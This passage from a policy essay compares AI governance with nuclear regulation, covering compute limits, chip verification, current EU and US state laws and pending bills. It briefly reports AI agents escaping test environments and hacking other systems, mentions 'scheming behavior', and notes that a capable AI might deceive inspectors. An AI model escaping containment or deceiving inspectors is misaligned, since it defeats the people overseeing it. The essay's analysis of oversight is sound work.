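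Their later essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, argues that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when a company develops it, so governments have many chances to intervene between development and deployment. Narayanan and Kapoor think this would hold even if AI began to improve itself. In their view, rules normally come late, and the history of reactors is a better guide for regulating AI than the history of the bomb.

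This argument is persuasive about the economy, since a hospital or a law firm will take years to reorganise itself around AI, however fast benchmark scores rise. It is less persuasive about the worst dangers, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for the average firm to catch up. The distinction between development and deployment also fails when a company uses its newest model to build the next one, because the model is then in use inside the company before any customer or regulator has seen it.

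Narayanan accepts part of this. In 2026 he wrote that human bottlenecks are useful because they keep people in control, and that AI research done without people could upset that balance. He thinks regulating such research would be better than limiting computing power. So even a leading sceptic of sudden change would like a rule on this capability, and the rule would do the most good if it took effect before AI research could run without people.

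### Whether AI could speed up the rule-makers

AI itself might help governments keep up. MacAskill and Moorhouse want AI tools for making deals, checking claims and advising on decisions to be in wide use before progress accelerates. They want people to start building these tools and to remove the bureaucratic obstacles to using them in government. An AI system could read thousands of pages of public comments overnight or look for loopholes in a draft treaty. It could also help verify an agreement by searching satellite images and company records for signs of cheating, though cheats could use AI to help fake the evidence.

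The delays in making nuclear rules came from governments that didn't want to agree, and from the years it took them to trust each other's promises. Drafting seldom held things up. Acheson's consultants wrote their plan for international control in about two months, and the committee that designed the modern inspection system needed eight. AI might shorten some of the delays by finding a bargain that both sides had missed. But MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that good decisions would still have to wait for human thinking and institutional schedules. A government would also have to trust the AI's advice, and Gromyko would hardly have accepted the Baruch Plan in 1946 just because an American machine had found it fair.

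## Whether anything in AI can be controlled as uranium was

Even with plenty of time, governments would need something in AI that they could control. The late nuclear rules worked partly because a bomb needs kilograms of a material that few people can make. Inspectors can look for the plants that make it and weigh what comes out. The nearest equivalent in AI is compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments can control compute more effectively than anything else developers need, and compares it with uranium in an appendix. Developers also need data and algorithms, the procedures by which a model learns, but people can easily copy and share those. Compute depends on chips, which are physical objects, so a government can stop someone from getting them.

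### Chips and uranium side by side

| Property | Fissile material | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | Needs an enrichment plant or a reactor | Very hard to make, but companies sell them by the million |
| Suppliers | A few countries enrich uranium or extract plutonium | One company makes most of the advanced chips |
| Detectability | Gives off radiation and leaves traces | Large data centers are visible, but their work is not |
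| Accounting | Inspectors weigh and measure it | Inspectors could count chips, but would also need to know what they did |
| Reuse | A bomb uses it up | A chip can work for years on many models |
| Copying the product | Every bomb needs more material | Anyone with the file can copy a trained model |

Advanced chips look easier to control than uranium because they have fewer suppliers. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them, using machines from the Dutch company ASML, and the American company Nvidia dominates their design. But Horowitz and Kahn write in AI Frontiers that smugglers have still taken large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips to China, and that Chinese companies may eventually learn to make their own. The history of uranium supports their caution, since an American-led group controlled nearly all known output in 1945 and still didn't prevent the Soviet bomb. Control over the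 chip supply should last longer because a chip industry is much harder to create than a mine, though China has a strong reason to end that control.

Large data centers are fairly easy to find because they hold thousands of chips and use a great deal of electricity. But satellite images don't show whether those chips are being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions. Training also leaves behind nothing like the uranium particles that inspectors found in a renovated workshop in Tehran, and an operator who wants to hide a training run can delete the records.

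Counting chips should be easier than accounting for plutonium. They are separate objects with serial numbers, so counting them would involve nothing like the 80 kg uncertainty at a large reprocessing plant. But inspectors would learn much less from the count. If they find all of a country's declared uranium in its civilian plants, they know that none of it is in a bomb. Finding a chip in its declared place doesn't show what it is used for, because the same chip can be used for a forbidden model one day and a hospital's scans the next.

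### When training gets cheaper

A rule on compute would therefore probably limit how much computation a developer may use to train one model. The total is roughly

number of chips × operations per second × share of capacity used × seconds

Suppose a treaty limits each training run to 10²⁶ operations. With 20,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second and running at 40 per cent of capacity, a developer would reach the limit in about 145 days. Suppose also that better methods cut the computation needed for an equally capable model to a third each year. After three years, training such a model would take a twenty-seventh of the computation. The same 20,000 chips could train it in less than six days, or about 740 chips could do it in 145 days, and either run would be far below the limit.

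This problem is much smaller for uranium. A skilled designer can make a bomb with less material, but physics limits how much less. Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, points out in a paper for the Federation of American Scientists that the IAEA could work out its significant quantities mostly from physical principles. He thinks it is much harder to say how much compute it takes to make a dangerous AI system, because data quality and training methods also matter.

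*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) recommends lowering the limit as methods improve, but each reduction would subject more developers to the controls, including some with ordinary computing facilities. Sastry and colleagues want governments to leave small-scale computing alone, partly to protect privacy, and to revisit the controls regularly. Those two recommendations will conflict if it becomes possible to train dangerous models on a small scale. Some specialised models that need little compute may already be dangerous.

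A compute limit would therefore work best on the first developers to reach a capability, who need the most chips, and less well on those who follow. The nuclear record is almost the reverse, because the later treaties restrained newcomers more than the first holders. Because followers need fewer chips, a compute limit would do the most good before or soon after the threshold, and one imposed ten years later might have little effect.

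### Nothing goes missing when someone copies a model

If a thief takes 8 kg of plutonium from a plant, inspectors have at least some chance of noticing because their accounts no longer match the plant's stock. Copying a model's weights leaves the original file in place, so the developer would have to notice the copying itself.

A model made up of a trillion numbers, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. It would fit on a pocket-sized drive, and a fast connection of 10 gigabits a second could send it abroad in about 13 minutes. The person who receives it can make as many copies as they like.

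Nuclear secrets also leaked, but they were only instructions. Even with A. Q. Khan's stolen designs, Pakistan had to build the centrifuges, enrich the uranium and make a bomb. A trained model is the result of the expensive work, so anyone who copies it can skip most of the steps comparable to those that nuclear rules control.

Controlling chips still matters after a model is stolen or publicly released, because running the model requires them. Running one copy takes far fewer chips than training does, but running a million takes large data centers. A government that controls chips could therefore limit uses that need many copies working at once, such as large-scale automated research, but it could do little about someone who needs one copy for a few weeks to help design a virus.

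### Checking what chips have done

Baker studied how governments verified nuclear treaties, meaning how they checked that the other parties were complying, and asked whether similar methods could work for training on large numbers of AI chips. Such a system might work roughly like this:

1. Each government declares its large data centers and the chips in them.
2. The chips keep a record of their work and sign it with a secret key built into the hardware, so that others can detect a forged or altered record.
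3. Inspectors visit to confirm that the declared chips are there and that nobody has tampered with them.
4. They compare the records with what the developer has declared, using methods that don't reveal the model or its data.
5. Intelligence agencies and inspectors look for undeclared data centers, as they do for secret nuclear plants.

Baker expects three main obstacles and finds a nuclear precedent for overcoming each. Governments would worry about secrecy, but nearly all of them have told inspectors where their nuclear plants are, and the superpowers told each other where they kept their missiles. Governments would also object to the cost, but Baker roughly estimates that inspecting data centers would cost about as much as nuclear inspections, or less. Finally, they would lack precedents and legal powers, but so did the IAEA when it started with research reactors, and every strong nuclear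 system grew out of a weaker one.

Baker thinks AI verification would be about as hard as nuclear verification if people first develop affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets, and set up a limited system that governments can later expand. He found no known major failure by the strongest verification system for each of nonproliferation, arms-limitation and test-ban treaties. But there were only a few known attempts at serious cheating, and the record would not include undiscovered violations.

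Some of the preparation for AI verification has begun. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), written by people from about two dozen institutions, including a centre for nuclear non-proliferation studies. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), over 100 researchers and engineers met in May 2026 to discuss how to produce evidence about AI systems without giving outsiders the weights. The forum post *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* calls AI verification an "orphaned problem" because many influential people had noticed it but nobody had organised work on it. It reports that participants at a two-day workshop in Berkeley mostly agreed on a first version to build.

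A test in August 2026 went further. AVERI, an institute that works on auditing AI, evaluated Google's Gemini model with questions Google could not see, while Google kept the model's weights hidden from AVERI. The hardware attested to what had run, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) explains that Google still had to be trusted for part of the process and that nobody published a safety score. The experiment shows that an auditor and a willing company can each protect their secrets during an evaluation. A treaty would need methods that also work against a government that is trying to cheat and may make its own chips.

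An AI treaty would also need a measurement that all sides accept. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors had to distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked identical from outside. They used a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads, and experts on both sides could accept the reading. Fujimoto and Benz argue in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) that no comparable test can show whether an AI system will cause harm. A treaty could instead limit computation, which is measurable, but its value would then depend on how well computation predicts danger.

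### Inspecting a country and checking a rival

*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) argues that people who propose nuclear-style verification for AI often confuse two tasks. The IAEA works inside states, checking that civilian nuclear programmes stay civilian. Verification between states, as under the INF Treaty or START, lets each government judge whether a rival is keeping to agreed limits. There is no standard method for the second task. The INF Treaty let inspectors into missile bases, while the test-ban monitoring network works entirely from a distance.

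The nuclear-weapon states are exempt from the IAEA's full inspections. An AI agency built on the same model could check that Brazil or Norway was not secretly training a dangerous system, but would leave the United States and China, which have the leading developers, free to train one. Restraining those two would require mutual verification, with each letting its main rival examine a technology it expects its future power to depend on.

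Panda and McKeon say that domestic and international politics were the main obstacle to thorough nuclear verification, although the available technology also limited it. The Center for Humane Technology's *We Need AI Treaties* takes nearly the opposite view, that rivals couldn't trust each other's promises and so couldn't agree on nuclear limits until they had the technology to check compliance.

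The SALT agreements of 1972 depended on satellites that could count missile launchers from space, which negotiators in 1946 didn't have. But inspectors could have visited missile bases long before 1987. The Soviet Union agreed to such visits only under Gorbachev, and no new instrument explains the change. It seems that technology limited which agreements were possible, but governments still had to be willing to sign them. If so, better chip verification is worth having but won't produce a treaty by itself.

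### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were trying to ban all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to visit suspicious sites. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. Khrushchev believed an American negotiator had already said two to four would be enough, which the Americans denied.

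Neither number was obviously right. Suppose there were 70 suspicious tremors a year and one was a bomb. Inspectors who chose sites at random would have about a 4 per cent chance of finding it with three visits, and 10 per cent with seven. If ten of the tremors were bombs, the chance of catching at least one would be about 37 per cent with three visits and 68 per cent with seven. Real inspectors would do better by choosing the most suspicious tremors. Even so, they might miss a single test with seven visits, though as few as three might be enough to deter a long series.

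Daley argues that each proposed number of inspections was a political judgment about how much uncertainty a government should accept. More inspections would give the Americans more confidence but, in the Soviet view, also more chances to spy. The two sides never agreed on a number, and in the summer of 1963 they settled for the Partial Test Ban, which left out underground tests. Governments could make a similar compromise on AI with a treaty that covers only the largest data centers. Such a treaty would be easier to sign, but developers might move the most important work to places it didn't cover.

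Daley imagines a more ambitious agreement in which the United States and China promise to declare any training run above a certain size in advance and let a joint body monitor it. Neither would have to stop, but each would get some warning of what the other was doing. The deal makes sense if both expect to keep competing and neither thinks a short lead will become permanent. A country that expects a small lead to bring lasting dominance has good reason to refuse, however good the monitoring technology is.

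Even if governments share an interest, Daley expects solving one problem to make another worse. Detailed records of how chips ran would help show that a developer had kept to its declaration but might also reveal how it trains its models. Better AI analysis would help inspectors find cheating in those records but also let them extract more secrets. Governments might respond by releasing less, and domestic opponents of the agreement could then point to the gaps and demand more inspections.

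### Twenty years of seismology

The test ban is also the best example of technical work that was ready when governments wanted it. Richards and Zavales write in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* that the main technical problems of monitoring a complete ban had all become apparent by 1963. Sweden later persuaded the disarmament conference in Geneva to set up a group of scientific experts, mostly seismologists, to work on them. Console's *The GSE Story* dates the decision to 22 July 1976, twenty years before the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty opened for signature.

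The group designed a system in which countries would share measurements from their own seismic stations, and tested it internationally in 1984. Two years later, under Gorbachev, the Soviet Union proposed exchanging much fuller seismic data. The group began a full-scale trial of a worldwide network in January 1995, while diplomats were negotiating the treaty. The diplomats adopted the seismic design and modelled three other networks on it, which detect sound in the air, sound in the oceans and radioactive material in the air. The four networks have about 300 stations and operate even though the treaty has never taken effect.

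The seismologists had several advantages. Their governments gave them a long mandate and let them choose their own leaders, and scientific institutions in many countries contributed money and equipment. They also worked inside an official conference, so diplomats knew them and their results. Panda and McKeon recommend that AI researchers likewise prepare now, even if an agreement looks unlikely, and propose an exchange between experts on verification. VCDNP's *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026) adds that negotiators need political and diplomatic skill as well as technical knowledge, and warns that fewer people may have that experience while arms control is stalled.

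But shock waves from an explosion cross borders without a government's consent. A training run produces no such signal, so monitoring AI would depend far more on the cooperation of the country being monitored. The seismologists could also spend twenty years on a problem that hardly changed. An underground explosion in 1996 shook the ground much as one had in 1976, whereas a verification method for today's AI chips may not work for the chips or training methods of 2030.

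### Companies, customers and the missing shock

Governments built the first bombs and owned the material in them, while private companies develop most advanced AI. The Federation of American Scientists compares the Manhattan Project's cost of less than $50 billion with the more than $400 billion invested in AI data centers. The American government therefore can't manage AI through secrecy and direct control, as it managed the bomb. It also knows less about AI than the companies do, whereas in 1945 the leading nuclear experts worked for it.

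Governments can still regulate AI that is privately owned. American utilities owned their reactors after 1954 but needed licences to build and run them. A company may even be easier to control than a rival state, since its own government can inspect, fine or close it without another country's agreement. In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (2026), LaRoche and Panda argue that governing AI at home is the harder and more urgent task, and should come before international frameworks.

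AI's many civilian uses are a bigger difficulty. Political scientists who compared 24 military technologies found that two properties affect whether countries can agree to limit them: how easily outsiders can tell military use from civilian use, and how widely armies and businesses use the technology. Long-range missiles are easy to recognise and have few other uses, so they suit arms control. Nuclear technology is hard to classify, but it has few enough uses that governments could let inspectors in without exposing much else. Drones and cyber weapons are hard to classify and widely used, and countries have barely managed to limit them.

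AI in general seems to belong with drones and cyber weapons. An inspector who saw everything a large data center did might learn about a country's banks, hospitals and armed forces as well as its AI research. But a treaty could cover only the largest models, which few developers train, and inspectors could concentrate on the computers used to train them. This would bring AI closer to the nuclear case if companies kept training separate from their ordinary business and dangerous models continued to need such large facilities.

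Publicly releasing an AI model has no good nuclear parallel. Panda and LaRoche write in Foreign Affairs that nuclear weapons have nothing comparable to the "public release of a generally usable, improvable, and potentially transformative capability" (quoted in Gibbons 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). France's 1955 publication of its method for extracting plutonium comes closest, but readers still needed a reactor and used fuel to apply it. A government could require companies to get permission before publishing a model's weights. It could also require them to offer the model only through their own servers, where they can refuse a customer or withdraw the model. Either rule has to be in place before the release, and it would bind only companies in countries that adopted it.

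Finally, AI may never have a disaster as visible as Hiroshima. Panda thinks its effects might spread gradually, as those of electricity and aviation did. The bombing of Hiroshima made the change obvious at once, and Congress passed a law within a year. Without a similar event, officials would have to use test results and forecasts to persuade voters to accept limits on a product that many of them find useful.

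Hiroshima didn't produce an international agreement, but later nuclear rules followed much smaller shocks, such as India's test and the discovery of Iraq's secret programme. AI could plausibly have incidents on this smaller scale. A shock would be most useful if officials already had a workable rule to adopt, as they did after Chernobyl.

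## The AI rules that already exist, compared with 1945

Legislators started earlier with AI than with the bomb. On the day of the New Mexico test, the United States had only an unpublished draft of a law on atomic energy. By December 2026, the European Union and three American states had laws on the most capable AI models, while people still disagreed about whether transformative AI was decades away or had begun to arrive. Some AI rules may therefore turn out to predate the capability threshold.

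These early AI laws require much less than the first nuclear law did. In 1946 Congress gave the government ownership of all the fissile material in the country. The AI laws mostly require companies to document how they manage risks and to report what goes wrong. Their value after the threshold depends on whether they give officials something to use once the danger is obvious.

### What is binding in December 2026

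The EU's AI Act contains the strongest powers. Companies that offer new general-purpose models in the EU have had to document them since August 2025. They must also test the most capable models for serious risks, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate a model itself, restrict its sale and fine the provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

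The Commission may soon use these powers for the first time. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web noted in October that some lawyers argue the Act's research exemption covers such testing.

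California's Senate Bill 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of the most capable ("frontier") models, which the law defines as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. All covered developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation.

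New York's RAISE Act resembles California's law but doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It also creates an office, within the department that supervises the state's banks and insurers, to oversee developers. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Neither California nor New York requires a company to get approval before it trains or releases a model.

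### What Congress has proposed

For a while it seemed Congress might weaken these state laws. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) describes a 269-page draft from June that would have overridden state AI-development laws for three years. Seven weeks later, two of its sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, introduced its central part as the FRONTIER Act. The May-Johnson bill moved about as fast, reaching Congress 58 days after Hiroshima. But none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

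Three proposals led the field in early December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain that each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws. They differ mainly in who does the testing and how much the regulator can demand:

- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act relies on independent organisations to check companies and sets no binding federal safety standards.
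- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also use independent checkers, but no company could release an advanced model without approval. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.
- The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before anyone used them, even internally. Developers would have to meet government standards and would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties.

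The SAFE AI Act would also let officials require "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and a set level of human oversight, which in effect would allow them to ban fully automated AI research. Most of the act would take effect only after 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states.

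None of these bills is law. Unpassed bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them.

### Maloy's bill and the Atomic Energy Act

Maloy, a Utah Republican, also introduced a narrower bill with Jacobs in July 2026, the ATOMIC Act, which borrows directly from nuclear law. U.S. Congress' *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act* (2026) would create an "Advanced Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation Program" under the agency that looks after American warheads. Scientists at the national laboratories would test the largest models for nuclear dangers and help developers reduce them. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (2026), the bill covers only developers that have invested at least $2 billion in AI over five years. The programme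 would last seven years and report to Congress within a year, then annually.

According to Deseret News (2026), the bill's definition of an "AI nuclear incident" includes a model giving help likely to serve someone unlawfully seeking a nuclear weapon, the loss of control of weapons or nuclear plants, and "scheming behavior" relating to them. It also includes "the generation of restricted data", the category Congress created in 1946 for information that is secret from the moment it exists.

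Princeton CITP's *AI “Born Secret”?* argues that the old restricted data rule may well already apply to AI. Suppose a student asks a chatbot about bomb physics, and it works out an unpublished design detail. The answer could be restricted data as soon as it appears, and neither the student nor the company would know. Only someone with a security clearance could recognise it, which is a good reason to have the weapons laboratories do the testing.

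Maloy's bill has no equivalent of the government ownership of nuclear material and plants that made the 1946 act strong. Andrew Caprio, a member of her staff, told Deseret News that the testing is "not putting guardrails on it" and that lawmakers would discuss guardrails later. The programme would resemble Teller's Reactor Safeguard Committee, which could study a reactor's dangers but only advise on them. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had proposed a broader testing programme at the Energy Department in *S. 2938* (2025), with fines of at least $1 million a day for developers that refused to take part.

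Caprio also argued that testing the biggest developers' models would in effect cover smaller developers too, since many of them train their models on the bigger models' answers. That may be true for the information the models contain, but it is less likely to be true for their safeguards, which a smaller developer can leave out.

### Which provisions would still be useful afterwards

A fixed technical limit would probably become outdated fastest. If the computation needed for a given capability fell to a third each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today could be matched in three years by one below even the EU's threshold. The IAEA had to extend its first inspection rules, which had a 100-megawatt limit, after about three years. Its figure for plutonium has lasted because it rests on physics. Legislators can reduce the problem by letting officials change the limit. The European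 Commission can adjust the EU's threshold itself, while a Californian agency must review the state's definitions every year but can only recommend changes.

Legal definitions last better when they describe a kind of harm or a subject instead of a machine. "Restricted data" has been in American law for eighty years and now covers the output of a technology its drafters did not foresee. California defines a catastrophic risk partly by its result, as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. That wording should still make sense after AI has changed a great deal. Definitions that decide who gets special treatment can last just as long, which makes them more dangerous. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's cut-off date for nuclear-weapon status still helps keep India out of the treaty.

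The power to stop a training run matters most before the threshold, because it is the only provision here that could prevent a dangerous capability from appearing. Afterwards, officials could still use it against the next model, but an order to a developer can't recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could stop issuing operating licences after Three Mile Island and use the time to write better rules, because the reactors stayed where they were. *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (Politico, 2026) describes a bill that would make companies build the technical means to shut down or slow their own models, which would help with a model that runs only on its developer's computers.

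Officials also have to be willing to use the power to order a halt. The 1946 act required presidents to make a yearly decision on the arsenal, but this didn't keep it small, and the Atomic Energy Commission approved Fermi 1 despite its own advisers' doubts. A government that thinks it is in a race with China might well be just as reluctant to order a halt.

Inspection rights would probably stay useful for longer. A company has a new model before its customers do, and may already be using it to build the next one. Inspectors who see only released models would miss any such work, much as those who counted Iraq's reactor fuel at Tuwaitha missed the work next door. The SAFE AI Act's testing before internal use is therefore more valuable than another report at release, and the EU's research exemption could become a serious gap.

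Inspection is more useful if a weakness found in one place is also fixed elsewhere. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025), which draws on civil nuclear power and aviation, proposes that a government agency investigate serious AI incidents with some access to the model's inner workings. The agency could then make every relevant company fix the weakness it found. American reactor regulators similarly began collecting reports of equipment failures and near misses after 1979. A company would find it harder to keep out its own government's inspectors than Iran has found it to keep out international ones. Unlike a reactor, however, a capable AI system might deceive the inspectors.

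A staffed regulator seems to be the most useful thing to set up early, because legislators can give it new jobs later. The IAEA had little to do at first, but when countries agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, they could assign the inspections to an agency that already had trained staff, written procedures and several years' practice. If they had first needed to create an agency, the treaty would probably have taken even longer to have any effect.

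But a regulator can be too small or have conflicting duties. The Atomic Energy Commission's regulatory staff fell far behind on licensing in the late 1960s. The June draft included $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that tests AI models. Companies have invested at least 4,000 times that annual amount in AI data centers. All three leading bills would put the new regulator in the Commerce Department, which exists to promote American business. That risks the same conflict between promotion and safety that led Congress to break up the Atomic Energy Commission.

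By these standards, the laws already in force are a mixed start. The EU has a regulator with inspection rights, and New York is about to have an oversight office. California mainly has definitions and a reporting channel. The federal government has an office that Congress has never formally established and a White House body called the SI Force. Hashim and colleagues report that the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

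### Pledges between governments

No binding international agreement covers frontier AI. On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to have outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

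Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). His term ends on 31 December, so he won't be in office for most of that year.

Nuclear pledges of this kind had very different results. The General Assembly voted in 1946 to seek the elimination of atomic weapons, but nothing came of it. Its 1961 resolution led to the Non-Proliferation Treaty only once the superpowers wanted one. The IAEA's guidelines on reporting accidents produced results fastest, because experts could quickly turn them into a treaty after Chernobyl.

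The Paris Call's promise to share alerts could serve the same purpose. Governments can agree to report accidents without settling who is ahead or letting rivals inspect their data centers. If the signatories now defined a serious incident and decided whom to tell, they would have a text ready when an accident made other countries want one. Guterres's framework is much more ambitious, and a year is very little time for it unless Washington and Beijing already want the same thing.

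### Buying time

Some people want to slow AI development until the rules catch up. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. One response in Congress is a bill that would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation track how far AI systems can develop their successors on their own, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides.

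Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wants a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the leading companies, and let the government block risky training. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

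The wait would lengthen the interval between generations of models by the largest proportion when progress is fastest. If each generation takes four months to build, ten generations take 40 months without the wait and 60 to 70 with a wait of two to three months after each. If AI cuts the building time to one month, ten generations take 10 months without the wait and 30 to 40 with it. However good the AI researchers become, the wait would allow no more than about six generations a year.

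Twenty or thirty extra months would be enough to pass a law like the 1946 one, which took a year, or to agree on a treaty about reporting accidents, but not for rivals to change their minds if they did so as slowly as the superpowers did before the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A company might avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps, so that no model is "much stronger" than the last.

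A bigger difficulty is that companies in other countries may not wait. If only American companies waited, 90 days would use up nearly all of their 93-day lead over the best Chinese open-weight model, although they may have stronger models in private. The extra time would also help little if nobody used it, and the American monopoly on the bomb is a discouraging precedent.

Gibbons makes a related case for giving the American government "space and time" to deal with advanced AI. Her argument starts with who makes the decisions. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and she sees a similar concentration of power in the heads of AI companies, who decide when to release models that could eventually harm millions of people. She finds this part of the comparison useful, although she thinks nuclear analogies are leading AI policy astray. One example of the rhetoric she has in mind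 is Energy Secretary Chris Wright calling the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in 2025.

Her comparison also shows why delaying a model's release could help. A missile arrives within half an hour, but most harm from a model comes after its release, when people misuse it, so a delay gives officials a real chance to act. Voters can at least remove a president, and some members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to use nuclear weapons first. But moving the decision from a chief executive to a single Commerce Secretary would only partly answer her concern.

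### Whether such rules protect the leaders

Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He means that established companies are shaping the rules to suit themselves. The worry is reasonable. A large company can spread the cost of audits and lawyers over billions in revenue, while a start-up can't. A licensing system might also make it risky to publish model weights, which would remove some of the leaders' cheapest competitors. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes a different objection, that the audits in the June draft could expose trade secrets.

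In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers, which gave the company's critics some evidence. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might even make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is today. That suggests Anthropic was protecting itself from regulation more than from competitors, but either motive is a reason not to let companies write the law.

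Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk had all backed Amodei's first call for a slowdown, in September. Their support isn't good evidence of their motives, because leading companies would support such rules either out of fear or to keep others out. Whom each rule would hold back is more informative. Fixed costs and licences burden newcomers most. A wait before using a much stronger model holds back the leading companies and lets the others catch up, so Sacks's charge fits that part of the plan poorly.

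A rule that favours incumbents can still reduce danger. The Non-Proliferation Treaty favoured the countries that already had nuclear weapons, which gave India and others a reason to stay out, but it probably helped limit the spread of those weapons.

Legislators can reduce the burden on newcomers by applying the heaviest duties only to the largest developers, as California does with its revenue threshold and Maloy does with her $2 billion threshold. But a small company that later uses cheaper methods to build a model as dangerous as theirs would escape most of the rules.
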